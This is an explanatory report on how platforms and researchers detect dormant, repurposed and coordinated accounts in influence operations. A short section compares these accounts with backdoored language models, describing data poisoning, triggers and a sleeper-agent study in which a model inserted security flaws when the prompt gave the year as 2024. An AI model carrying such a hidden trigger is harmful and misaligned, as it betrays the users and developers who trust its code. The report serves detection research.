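# What influence-operation takedowns reveal about detecting dormant coordinated behavior

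## Dormant accounts, hidden triggers and how each is investigated

An influence operation is an organized effort to shape public debate while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and commercial firms have run them. Operators work mostly through social media accounts under invented names, pages that pose as local news outlets, and websites that imitate real newspapers. Many keep some of these idle for months or years before using them.

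AI researchers face a similar problem. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can behave normally in every ordinary test and then do something harmful when a particular phrase or date appears in its input. Investigators in both fields want to find dormant accounts or hidden triggers before they cause harm, but they may have very little evidence to examine.

### Takedowns and Meta's definition

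A takedown is a platform's removal of a whole network of accounts or pages, often followed by a public report. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such reports since 2017. *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* is a typical one. It covers Meta's 2024 removal of seven Facebook accounts, 23 Pages, one Group and 20 Instagram accounts, which promoted about a dozen fictitious Russian-language news brands. Meta listed the brands, their Telegram and TikTok channels, their follower counts and about $4,000 in advertising. It also reported links to people operating from Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, but did not publish the records behind that finding.

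Meta calls the offense coordinated inauthentic behavior, which in the Moldova case meant coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, is broader because it no longer requires that a network primarily seek to manipulate public debate. It requires that false identities be central and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. TikTok still has a condition similar to the one Meta dropped. In *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, Pegum (2024) defines covert influence operations as networks that mislead people or TikTok's systems and also influence public discussion of important social issues.

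Meta judges these networks by their behavior, not by what they post, so in principle it can act against an account that has posted nothing if some other trace connects the account to an operator. By August 2026, Meta had disrupted 53 such networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). These counts exclude an unknown number of networks that Meta missed.

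### Platform evidence and outside evidence

Platforms hold records that nobody else can see. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists IP addresses (the numerical addresses of internet connections), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Such records let a platform establish infrastructure overlap, which means that supposedly unrelated accounts share devices, servers, domains or email patterns that tie them to one operator. DiResta used to analyze takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 such studies between 2019 and 2024.

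Outside researchers work from public posts, profiles and website records. They can use the posts to build a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behavior is more alike than chance would explain. They can also follow an operation across platforms, as companies sometimes do. Pegum reports that in September 2024 TikTok removed 42 accounts aimed at German politics after finding that they coordinated through a separate messaging service.

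Neither kind of evidence reliably identifies the person in charge. Technical signals might make Twitter confident that a network was operating from China, DiResta writes, without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Outside researchers can sometimes establish even less. In October 2026 the network-analysis firm Graphika described an account on X (formerly Twitter) with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. According to Graphika's *The #Americans*, the account was dormant from 2022 to 2024. It now posts pro-China and divisive American content, which accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked operation, amplify. Tang (2026) reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked the account or the original operator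 had sold or otherwise lost it. X's login records might settle this, but Graphika does not have them.

Outsiders can check a platform's conclusions only if the platform shares its data. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers posts from six networks it had removed, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. The Stanford group and a partner published their own analysis six days later. When X announced in August 2026 that it had found a bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, it did not name any accounts or operators, as the technology news site TNW noted in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

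Pegum, a TikTok executive, maintains that most inauthentic behavior visible from outside does not belong to covert influence networks, which hide their links much more carefully. If so, outside research will tend to catch careless operators, which is another reason to treat its findings with caution. Outsiders cannot easily test Pegum's claim, however, because TikTok holds the evidence.

### Four kinds of dormancy

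A dormant account shows little or no activity over a long period. Investigators use the term for several situations, each of which leaves different evidence.

Some operators register accounts, often in bulk, and store them without ever using them. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts of this sort in 2026. The useful evidence is the registration signal, meaning any trace left when an account is created, such as an odd name or a burst of sign-ups. The platform can see nearly all of these traces, while an outsider can see only an empty profile and perhaps a creation date.

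Other accounts were active once and went quiet. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) describes a large group of automated accounts that posted little and then stayed silent for years. The paper argues that the owner was unlikely to have forgotten the accounts or lost the passwords, because creating so many takes effort and they were still worth money. This does not show that anyone planned to use them again. Ordinary people often abandon accounts, so silence alone is weak evidence.

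A repurposed account has a real or unrelated past and now serves a new operator or purpose. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) limits the term to accounts that have changed substantially, in a way that gives them a new identity or purpose and misleads the public about their history. A period of silence is common but not necessary. In the state-linked datasets that Twitter had published, repurposed accounts were more likely than others to have been dormant for a long time beforehand. The researchers saw no such pattern among popular accounts. Outsiders can detect the change if someone has kept old copies of the profile, and Elmas and colleagues relied on an archive holding a 1% sample of tweets.

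Operators can also hold websites in reserve. In October 2026 the threat-intelligence firm Alethea traced fake articles to imitations of the Israeli site Walla! and the French titles Le Parisien and Le Point. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), someone had registered the two French-looking domains seven seconds apart on May 12, 2025, and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. Alethea attributes them to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, and concludes that the operators held the sites in reserve for 17 months. Outsiders can consult domain registration records, so they can see more of an idle website than of an idle account. Even so, Alethea's account of these domains starts from posts already circulating, and the matching registration times helped link the sites after the campaign had begun.

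### Why operators want aged assets

An old account may get past defenses aimed at new accounts. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) examined bots that pushed topics into Turkey's trending list. Among those that Twitter had not suspended by February 2023, 65% had started operating more than a year after their creation. The paper suggests that operators were waiting out a filter on new accounts. But the operators may simply have been buying replacements from a supplier of old accounts, since new bots tended to start operating around the times when Twitter purged earlier ones.

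An old account may also predate a platform's current rules. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, alleged that Beijing controlled 5 to 10 million accounts created before the company tightened its sign-up controls, according to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*. An established account may also come with an audience, and Graphika points out that 200,000 existing followers offer a reach that most Spamouflage personas lack.

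Prices give a rough idea of what an account's age is worth. To open a new account, an operator usually needs a phone number that can receive a verification code, and University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average cost of one verification at $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain in the year to July 2025. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, at a median price of $157. The comparison is loose, because the second figure is an asking price and reflects followers and subject matter as well as age. But the gap is several hundredfold, which leaves plenty of room for one party to create and store accounts and sell them to another. *Investigating Coordinated 'Social' Targeting of High-Profile Twitter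 Accounts* (2020) cites earlier work showing that some sellers held Twitter accounts for up to a year before sale to make them more credible.

Operators do not always age their accounts, and detecting dormancy does not help against those willing to lose new ones. The Doppelgänger campaign that used 17-month-old websites ran mostly on new accounts. About 50 were a month old, and most of the thousand or more accounts that amplified them were two days old when the posting began. X suspended many of the accounts within days, but Alethea estimates that they had produced about 150,000 posts by then.

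### Hidden behavior in language models

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, a piece at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a computer shows the model a great deal of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The weights are then stored in a file and normally stay fixed, whatever anyone asks the model.

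When someone enters a prompt, the computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through many layers, combining them with the model's weights at each step. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one prompt to the next and exist only while the model is running. Researchers can record them and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect some property of the model's state, such as whether it is about to give a harmful answer.

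A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a context. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model acquires a behavior its developer did not intend. A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that makes it act harmfully when the trigger is present and normally otherwise. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained one to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

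As on social media, what investigators can see depends on their access. A person using a chatbot sees prompts and answers. The developer can also inspect the weights and internal activations, and so can anyone else if the weights have been released for download. One large difference is that a backdoor is already in the weights before its trigger arrives, though it can be hard to recognize. An unused account contains nothing of its future posts, which its operator may not have decided on yet.

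The word "activation" causes confusion because it has two meanings. People who track influence operations mean that a dormant account has come into use. A model's activations are internal values that it computes for every input, and a backdoored model computes them whether or not the trigger is present. "Reactivation" is the safer word for an account or website that comes into use after a period of silence.

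### Measuring a detector

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to an influence operation and the rest to ordinary people. A detector flags 80 of the operation's accounts and 100 ordinary ones, 180 in total. Recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, which is 80 of 180, or about 44%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that the detector flags, which is 100 of 9,900, or about 1%.

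Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how rare the bad accounts are. If the same 100 accounts were on a platform of a million, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would still catch 80 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 ordinary users, and its precision would drop below 1%. Precision is higher when bad accounts are common. One of the classifiers that Elmas and colleagues tested on popular accounts had a precision of 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 37.4%, which was possible only because repurposed accounts outnumbered the rest of the test set by nearly five to one. If one account in a hundred were repurposed, the same classifier would have a precision of about 2%.

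Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the operation's account had the higher score in 95% of possible pairings in the example, the AUROC would be 0.95. AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms an analyst will face.

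To calculate a detector's recall, one must know about every bad case, including those it missed. Researchers who plant backdoors in models know which models have one and what triggers it. A platform searching for dormant accounts has no complete list of them, so a takedown can show that a method found some dormant accounts, but not what share of them it found. It can still show whether the platform found the accounts before anyone had used them, and on what evidence.

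## Coordinated and repurposed accounts on Twitter and X, 2019 to 2026

For several years, Twitter published the posts of influence networks it had removed. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, count more than 141 of these datasets, from 21 countries. Outside researchers could use them to test detection methods on accounts that Twitter had already tied to an operation. Many of the methods they tested search for accounts that behave too much alike.

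### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) generalized these methods in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so accounts that behave unusually alike are probably coordinating. For example, several accounts taking turns with the same username would be suspicious, although a single account changing its username would not.

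1. Choose a behavioral trace. The researcher guesses what the operators are likely to do and picks something that would give it away, such as shared links, repeated images, posting times or profile details.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as each link. The entries record how often the account used the item. Researchers usually leave out accounts with very little activity.
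3. Give rare items more weight. Two accounts that both mention a celebrity may have little else in common, while two that share an obscure link are more interesting. A common formula, TF-IDF, multiplies each entry by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that used the item.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and connect the two with a link of that strength.
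5. Drop the weak links. Some of the case studies kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1%.
6. Read off the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that the remaining links hold together.

Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person then inspect each cluster, because the procedure doesn't show who is behind the accounts or whether they intend harm.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four accounts and four links. A 1 means the account posted the link, and a 0 means it did not.

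| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine similarity of two rows is the sum of the products of their entries in each column, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A and B posted the same three links, so their similarity is 3 / (√3 × √3) = 1, the maximum. A and C have one link in common, so their similarity is 1 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.41.

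Weighting can change the similarity scores a good deal. The three accounts that posted anything all posted link 3. If the calculation covers only those three, TF-IDF gives link 3 a weight of log(3/3), which is zero. The similarity of A and C then drops to zero, while A and B still score 1.

Account D has posted nothing, so its row has a length of zero. The formula divides by that length, so D's similarity to any other account is undefined. Even if the same person owned A, B and D, the method could not connect D to the others.

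Accounts with only one or two posts cause a different problem. Two strangers who had each posted only link 1 would score a perfect 1. Researchers set a minimum level of activity to avoid such false matches, but this also excludes nearly dormant accounts. A lower minimum would bring these accounts back, along with many false matches.

Profile details partly solve this problem, since even a silent account has a creation date and perhaps a picture. Pacheco and colleagues list both as possible traces. But many unrelated people join a platform on the same day, so a shared creation date needs supporting evidence.

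### Five case studies

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace each time.

| Trace | Setting | Minimum activity | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared usernames | Accounts that people had looked up in a bot-detection service | 10 log entries | 7,879 accounts that had shared usernames |
| Matching images | The 2019 Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
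| Identical sequences of hashtags | The 2018 US midterm elections | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts, in 617 daily instances |
| Shared retweets | The White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria's civil war | 10 retweets | Two groups, one promoting the White Helmets and one attacking them |
| Posts in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrency promotion | 8 tweets | Groups talking up coins, apparently to inflate their price, along with spam and advertising |

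Some of the username sharing was plainly deceptive. Twenty-three accounts used the same username within five days in March 2017, possibly to keep a notorious persona active after people had reported it. Another six accounts shared seven usernames, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and seem to have sought donations from both sides.

Other clusters were less sinister. The largest hashtag group on one day consisted of 404 accounts that had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message whenever someone died from gun violence. Two accounts matched because both had shared an animal-welfare group's list of endorsed candidates. These accounts were coordinated in the sense that they did not act independently, but their users may not have been hiding anything.

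Coordinated accounts are also not necessarily automated. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of the case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored like humans, so a search for bots would have missed them.

The method depends on guessing which trace will reveal coordination. Hashtags and timing are often good guesses. PRISONBREAK, a network of Iran-related accounts that switched on and off together, was later exposed partly through matching hashtags and posting hours. But Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, object that such assumptions are too rigid. They show coordinated accounts acting within six hours of each other in one case and more than half a week apart in another. Their alternative learns groups using only account names and the times of the accounts'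 actions. It requires no guess about hashtags or links, but it still works only on accounts that have acted.

### Testing the method on known operations

Pacheco and colleagues checked some of their clusters by hand, but they had no list of the accounts they should have found. Luceri and colleagues had such a list for operations that Twitter had attributed to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They took 49 million tweets from these operations and from ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, then built networks from five traces: shared retweets, shared links, hashtag sequences, similar text and very fast retweets.

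Dropping weak links worked poorly. With the settings from earlier studies, the average AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace. Luceri and colleagues then tuned the settings on the labeled data, but the averages reached only 0.52 to 0.72.

Ranking accounts instead of links gave better results. A strong link shows that an account closely resembles at least one other. The ranking used eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account has links to many accounts that are themselves well connected. Keeping only the accounts with high centrality raised precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall, which suggests that resembling many accounts, even weakly, is better evidence of coordination than closely resembling one.

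Luceri and colleagues also combined the five networks, because accounts coordinate differently from one operation to another. The network of shared links included 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the network of shared retweets included 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. The combined network, which linked two accounts if any of the five did, included between 84% and 97% of each country's accounts and had an average AUROC of about 0.83. The remaining 3% to 16% of known operation accounts had no link in any of the networks, so no method of ranking accounts within them can find those accounts.

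With all the countries pooled, a classifier trained on each account's position in the combined network had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. In another test, a classifier trained on accounts from earlier years identified accounts that took part in later operations with nearly perfect precision. This method can't identify an account until it has posted something that other accounts have also posted, because before then the account has no useful position in the network.

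These results probably overstate how well the method works. The data included the full histories of the operation accounts but at most 100 tweets from each control account. In the Chinese data, operation accounts averaged roughly 2,700 tweets and ordinary users 46, so the operation accounts had far more chances to match one another. About one account in 17 belonged to an operation, presumably a much higher share than on Twitter as a whole, so precision there would be lower. Luceri and colleagues also note that Twitter did not explain how it had identified the accounts. Any mistakes it made would carry over into every test that relies on its labels.

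### Apparent cooperation between states

A comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a finding. Wang and colleagues studied interactions among the accounts in Twitter's archive and reported deliberate cooperation among thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on 26 campaigns from 16 countries and added control users who had discussed the same topics.

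For retweets and replies, Pantè and colleagues gave each account a suspiciousness score by multiplying two fractions. The first is the share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other state's accounts. The second is the number of those retweets or replies divided by the number of posts the other state's accounts had written. An account that made 100 retweets, 10 of them from a foreign network that had written 1,000 posts, would score 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The researchers then tested whether operation accounts tended to score higher than ordinary users. They ran similar tests on shared links, hashtags, retweets and text.

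None of the 197 tests found a statistically significant difference. Qatar's accounts had seemed related to those of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates when the researchers added up their interactions, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, meaning that differences at least that large would appear nearly half the time without any coordination. People who follow the same events tend to retweet each other and use the same hashtags, regardless of who they work for.

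This does not prove that the states never worked together. Some of the groups, such as Qatar's 29 accounts and Bangladesh's 11, may have been too small to reveal a real effect. Pantè and colleagues also concede that choosing control users by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow. But a map of who retweeted whom is now not enough evidence to claim that states cooperated.

### Turkish accounts after a takedown

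Researchers can also use a released dataset to look for accounts the platform missed. In June 2020 Twitter published data on 7,340 removed accounts it linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, started from 13 live accounts that had often interacted with the removed ones and posted similar material. They collected the followers of these 13 and the accounts the 13 followed, excluded President Erdoğan and everyone he followed, and kept only accounts created in 2020. Of the 7,973 that remained, Twitter had suspended 2,454 (31%) by December 2021.

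The old accounts had helped launch the new ones. In January 2020, the accounts in Twitter's dataset interacted with the newer group 530 times, mostly by retweeting it. Nearly all the old accounts that were still active stopped posting that month. Twitter may have suspended them all at once, or the operators may already have been moving to replacements.

Merhi and colleagues also searched for direct successors, which they call sequels. For each removed account, they found the live account with the most similar username. They accepted the pair if the usernames were almost identical. If the usernames were only moderately similar, they also required a similar display name, a similar profile description, or at least two other users with whom both accounts had interacted. This produced 169 pairs, and in some the new username was little more than the old one with a two-digit number at the end. With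 thousands of candidates for each removed account, some matches may be coincidences. But some owners wrote in their profiles that Twitter had suspended their previous account and this was the new one.

Not all operators elsewhere made their replacement accounts so easy to find. The same technique found 151 pairs between two of Twitter's Chinese datasets but only three between two Russian ones.

Some of the Turkish users had prepared for suspension. Across the removed and live groups, 180 accounts described themselves as backups for another account. These backups were active rather than dormant. Between 86% and 90% of their posts were retweets, so they were already amplifying other accounts and could gain followers before they were needed. A silent backup would have had no such audience, and outsiders would have had little except its name to match it to another account.

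It is unclear how many of the 7,973 accounts belonged to the operation, because real AKP supporters use the same slogans and join the same groups, and Twitter also suspends people for spam and abuse. Merhi and colleagues trained a text classifier on the removed accounts and tested it on the newly suspended accounts mixed with 3,000 ordinary Turkish users. It flagged 79% of the suspended accounts, but about 35% of the accounts it flagged were ordinary users. This is some evidence of a link between the removed accounts and the newly suspended ones, but far too little to justify action against any one person.

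### Repurposed accounts and the Hong Kong protests

Operators who need established accounts quickly can buy them. In August 2019, Twitter's *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* disclosed 936 accounts from mainland China that the company said were part of a state-backed effort to undermine the protest movement there. China blocks Twitter, and many of the accounts had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but some had used specific mainland IP addresses that were exempt from the block.

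*Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019), an analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), quotes Twitter's announcement that it had also suspended about 200,000 accounts before they were "substantially active". Many of these had appeared after its initial suspensions. The public archive covered only the most active part of the campaign, 936 accounts, so outsiders could study those but not the much larger group that Twitter had caught early. Twitter did not explain how it had recognized that larger group.

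Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019), in *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall*, examined the archive for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Many of the accounts had begun as spam or marketing accounts. They had tweeted in Indonesian, Arabic, English, Korean, Japanese and Russian, on subjects from British football to pornography, and Chinese became more common only after mid-2017. More than 630 tweets contained phrases such as "test new owner". In October 2016 a tweet in Indonesian from one account, which had 14,000 followers, advertised an auction of the account. The account's next tweet, four days later, announced a new owner.

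One account that DFRLab found opened in July 2009, posted advertisements in English into 2010, and then went silent until 2019, when it started posting about Hong Kong. Of the 936 accounts in the archive, 119 were created on August 30, 2017, and 97 on August 16, together 23% of the total. These clusters are easy to see because Twitter had already picked out the accounts. Among everyone who joined Twitter on those two days, a hundred or so accounts a day would have been far less conspicuous.

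Only 112 of the accounts posted about the Hong Kong protests, in about 1,600 of the 3.6 million tweets. A larger campaign, with 618 accounts and at least 38,732 tweets, had attacked the exiled businessman Guo Wengui since April 2017. Uren and colleagues conclude that the operators were surprised by the protests and bought old accounts as a shortcut. If so, the accounts may have been silent for long periods because a spammer had finished with them or a dealer had not yet sold them, and the gaps do not show that a government was holding them in reserve for Hong Kong. A smaller campaign in early 2018, against the detained publisher Gui Minhai, relied mainly on clean accounts that seemed to exist only for influence operations.

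Uren and colleagues also saw signs of organized work in the timing of the posts. Posts about Guo largely followed the working week, and one user repeated the same tweet 41 times, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour. ASPI found a similar pattern in data Twitter released in June 2020, where accounts claiming to be in the United States were busiest during Beijing business hours.

None of this could confirm that the Chinese government was responsible. Uren and colleagues did not have the records behind Twitter's attribution and assumed it was correct. ASPI staff also identified, in The Strategist's *China’s information warfare darkens the doorstep of Twitter and Facebook*, at least a couple of suspended people who were probably innocent. Twitter had apparently suspended them because they posted about China and security and had bought fake followers.

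### Detecting a change of use

Elmas and colleagues' definition of repurposing excludes many of the Hong Kong accounts, because the operators often left the old profile and foreign-language tweets in place. A change of language is a better signal for these accounts, but it appears only once the new owner starts posting.

To find accounts that conceal their past, Elmas and colleagues used old profiles of 446 million accounts, 59 million of which had changed their username. The simplest version of their classifier flags one of these accounts if its display name and description also changed almost completely. They eventually flagged about 106,000 accounts as possibly repurposed. Because the classifier has a high false-positive rate, these are better treated as leads than as a count, and the researchers advise having an expert check each case.

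An account may look dormant because its tweets were deleted. About 32% of the repurposed accounts in the study had lost at least one tweet around the time their usernames changed, compared with 5% of other accounts that changed usernames. If an account opened in 2015 and its earliest visible tweet is from 2018, it may have been dormant for three years, or someone may have deleted three years of tweets. Researchers at Stanford saw gaps of this length in networks from the Middle East and suspected deletion, but they could not prove it without the old usernames.

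Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, study how an account's behavior changes. They convert its history into a string of symbols for posts, retweets, replies and pauses, and a second string for content such as links and hashtags. They split the strings into sessions at long pauses and measure how much each session differs from the one before. A classifier then compares the pattern of differences with the patterns of known accounts.

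Across 32 campaigns, the new behavior-change method had an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Matching posting times scored 0.76, matching hashtags 0.56 and matching retweets 0.53. But matching retweets and matching posting times both did better on a network of cryptocurrency bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts. Both scored 0.99, against 0.94 for behavior change, because the bots shared so much content and posted at such distinctive hours.

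Ariyarathne and colleagues say that sudden activity after a long dormant period might deserve attention. Their classifier needs at least three sessions to measure two changes, so it can assess a dormant account only if the account has an earlier history or has become active again. *Beyond Content* (2026) also assesses each account by its own public history, without links to other accounts, and has the same limit. The tests on the 32 campaigns used equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts, so precision would be lower on a live platform.

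### X's removals in 2026

Twitter released its last datasets to researchers the day before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, in what DiResta calls its first public takedown in years. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that about 200 of these accounts had allegedly focused on opposing AI data centers. They complained about electricity prices, strain on the grid and companies that profit at consumers' expense.

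X did not say how the other 99.9% of the accounts were being used, according to Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*. They might have been dormant or posting advertisements or pornography. Because X had not named any of them, outsiders could not look up creation dates, changes of language or gaps in activity. They also could not establish whether the 200,000 accounts formed a single network.

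In October, X suspended another 13,000 accounts that it allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026), published less than three weeks before the US midterm elections. There is no sign that X released data on these accounts either.

Researchers have continued to use older data. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (October 2026) relies on 26 labeled datasets that Seckin and colleagues had already compiled. Such data is still useful for comparing methods, but a detector that does well on it may be recognizing habits that operators have since abandoned. Researchers outside X can also still collect public posts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines Chinese-language accounts that appear among Japanese posts on X and identifies coordination by finding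 the same wording across several accounts. But without X's own findings for comparison, it is hard to know how many accounts such a search misses.

Released posts also help researchers judge whether an operation mattered. DiResta argues that a large number of fake accounts shows effort rather than impact, since a network can post for months without anyone paying attention. The six networks in Twitter's October 2022 release, which targeted that year's US midterms, had produced 705,864 tweets, about 84% of which received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, so the networks occasionally reached people, but Americans' own posts dominated the conversations they were trying to enter. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* puts the audience of the accounts that X announced in August 2026 in the thousands of followers, which is the best available clue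 to their impact.

Likes measure only part of an operation's impact, though. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, alleged that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest to stop people finding out what is happening. Zhang reports similar complaints from Chinese-language users about the November 2022 protests. Such spam can work even if it gets no likes. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know what people saw when they searched.

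## Meta's 2026 removal of 575,000 accounts that had hardly been used

An account that has posted nothing cannot appear in a coordination network, but the platform still has a record of its creation. Meta used such records to find and disable more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), someone had used a script to create them in bursts, mostly in Pakistan. The operator was probably storing them until they looked old enough to pass as genuine.

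Meta classed the accounts as stockpiled for scams, not as an influence operation. It removed them under its fraud policies, and nothing it published suggests that anyone meant to use them for politics. They are still as hard to detect as dormant influence accounts, because no one can tell from an unused account what its eventual user wants. The scam label is therefore partly a guess about how the accounts would be used, and Meta does not describe any fraud they had committed.

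For Meta, 575,000 is a small number of accounts to remove. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last three months of 2025, or about half a million an hour. The case is interesting because Meta found the 575,000 accounts with so little behavior to examine.

### Why behavioral classifiers failed

A behavioral classifier turns an account's activity into numbers, such as friend requests sent, groups joined and messages containing links, and learns which combinations are typical of abuse. These numbers are all zero for an account that an influence operation has not yet used, and also for the account of someone who signed up and never came back. The classifier gives identical inputs the same score, so it has to flag both accounts or neither.

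User complaints don't help either, because unused accounts give users nothing to complain about. Meta therefore recommends adding structural and linguistic evidence to behavioral detection.

Registration leaves some evidence, including a name, contact details, a device and a time. Meta says several signals exposed the Pakistani network, including some at registration that differed from the usual pattern of sign-ups. It describes only one signal, the names, in any detail.

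### Names that no Hindi speaker would choose

The accounts had Hindi names that a program seems to have assembled without regard for how the language works. Meta contrasts one of them, ससस ककक, which is the letter for "s" three times and then the letter for "k" three times, with a real name, उज्जवल कश्यप (Ujjwal Kashyap).

A Hindi reader could sound this name out as something like "sasas kakak", although Meta calls it unpronounceable. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a consonant normally carries a short "a" unless another mark changes or removes it. The name still matters for detection because hardly anyone would choose it.

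A crude rule would make too many mistakes. For example, a rule that flagged every Hindi name written only with plain consonants, with no vowel signs or joined letters, would catch ससस ककक but also कमल (Kamal), an ordinary first name.

A better method is to estimate from genuine names how often each letter follows the one before it, then multiply the probabilities for the letters in a new name. Suppose a typical letter has a 1 in 20 chance of following the one before it, and an immediate repetition has a 1 in 500 chance. The name ससस ककक has four repetitions, so it would be 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or about 390,000, times less likely than a name with four typical pairs in their place. These probabilities are invented, and Meta has not explained how its detector works, but the example shows that a platform would not need a list of every real name.

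Rare names, nicknames and typing errors would also get low scores, and a real person might well sign up with a nonsense name such as ससस ककक. A strange name is therefore weak evidence on its own, but much stronger when many appear in a single burst of sign-ups. If one genuine sign-up in 1,000 had a nonsense name, about 39% of batches of 500 unconnected sign-ups would contain at least one, and fewer than one batch in a billion would contain ten or more.

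Meta does not explain why accounts created mostly in Pakistan had Hindi names. Perhaps the operator wanted them to pass as Indian. Pakistan's national language, Urdu, is close to Hindi in speech but uses an Arabic-based alphabet, so the people running the program may not have been able to read its output. That would explain why they missed such obvious mistakes.

### How mass production leaves patterns

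Ordinary people open accounts at different times, on different phones and for their own reasons. A program that opens accounts repeats the same instructions, so the accounts are alike in anything its author did not think to vary. Even deliberate variation can look wrong, because names made from random letters do not differ from one another the way real names do.

An operator with ten accounts can invent each persona by hand, but one with 575,000 has to automate the work and probably won't check most of the results. At one minute per persona, one person would need more than three years of eight-hour days, without a day off.

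Many of these patterns are easy to remove once the operator knows about them. The program could combine first names and surnames from a list of real people, in realistic proportions, and open the accounts over several months instead of in bursts. This would cost almost nothing. Meta has published an example of the faulty names, so other operators now know what to fix, and names may not remain a useful signal for long.

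Hiding technical links is more expensive, because the operator has to pay for each additional account. Some influence operators already do it. Meta describes a Russian network that registered with phone numbers from the places where its invented people supposedly lived. An Iranian network aimed at African countries used proxy addresses, which conceal where a connection comes from, and "clean" devices to limit infrastructure overlap. But Meta removed only 16 Facebook accounts from the Russian network and 23 from the Iranian one. At the average prices the Cambridge researchers found, phone verification for 575,000 accounts would cost about $57,500 in Britain or $149,500 in the United States, not including devices.

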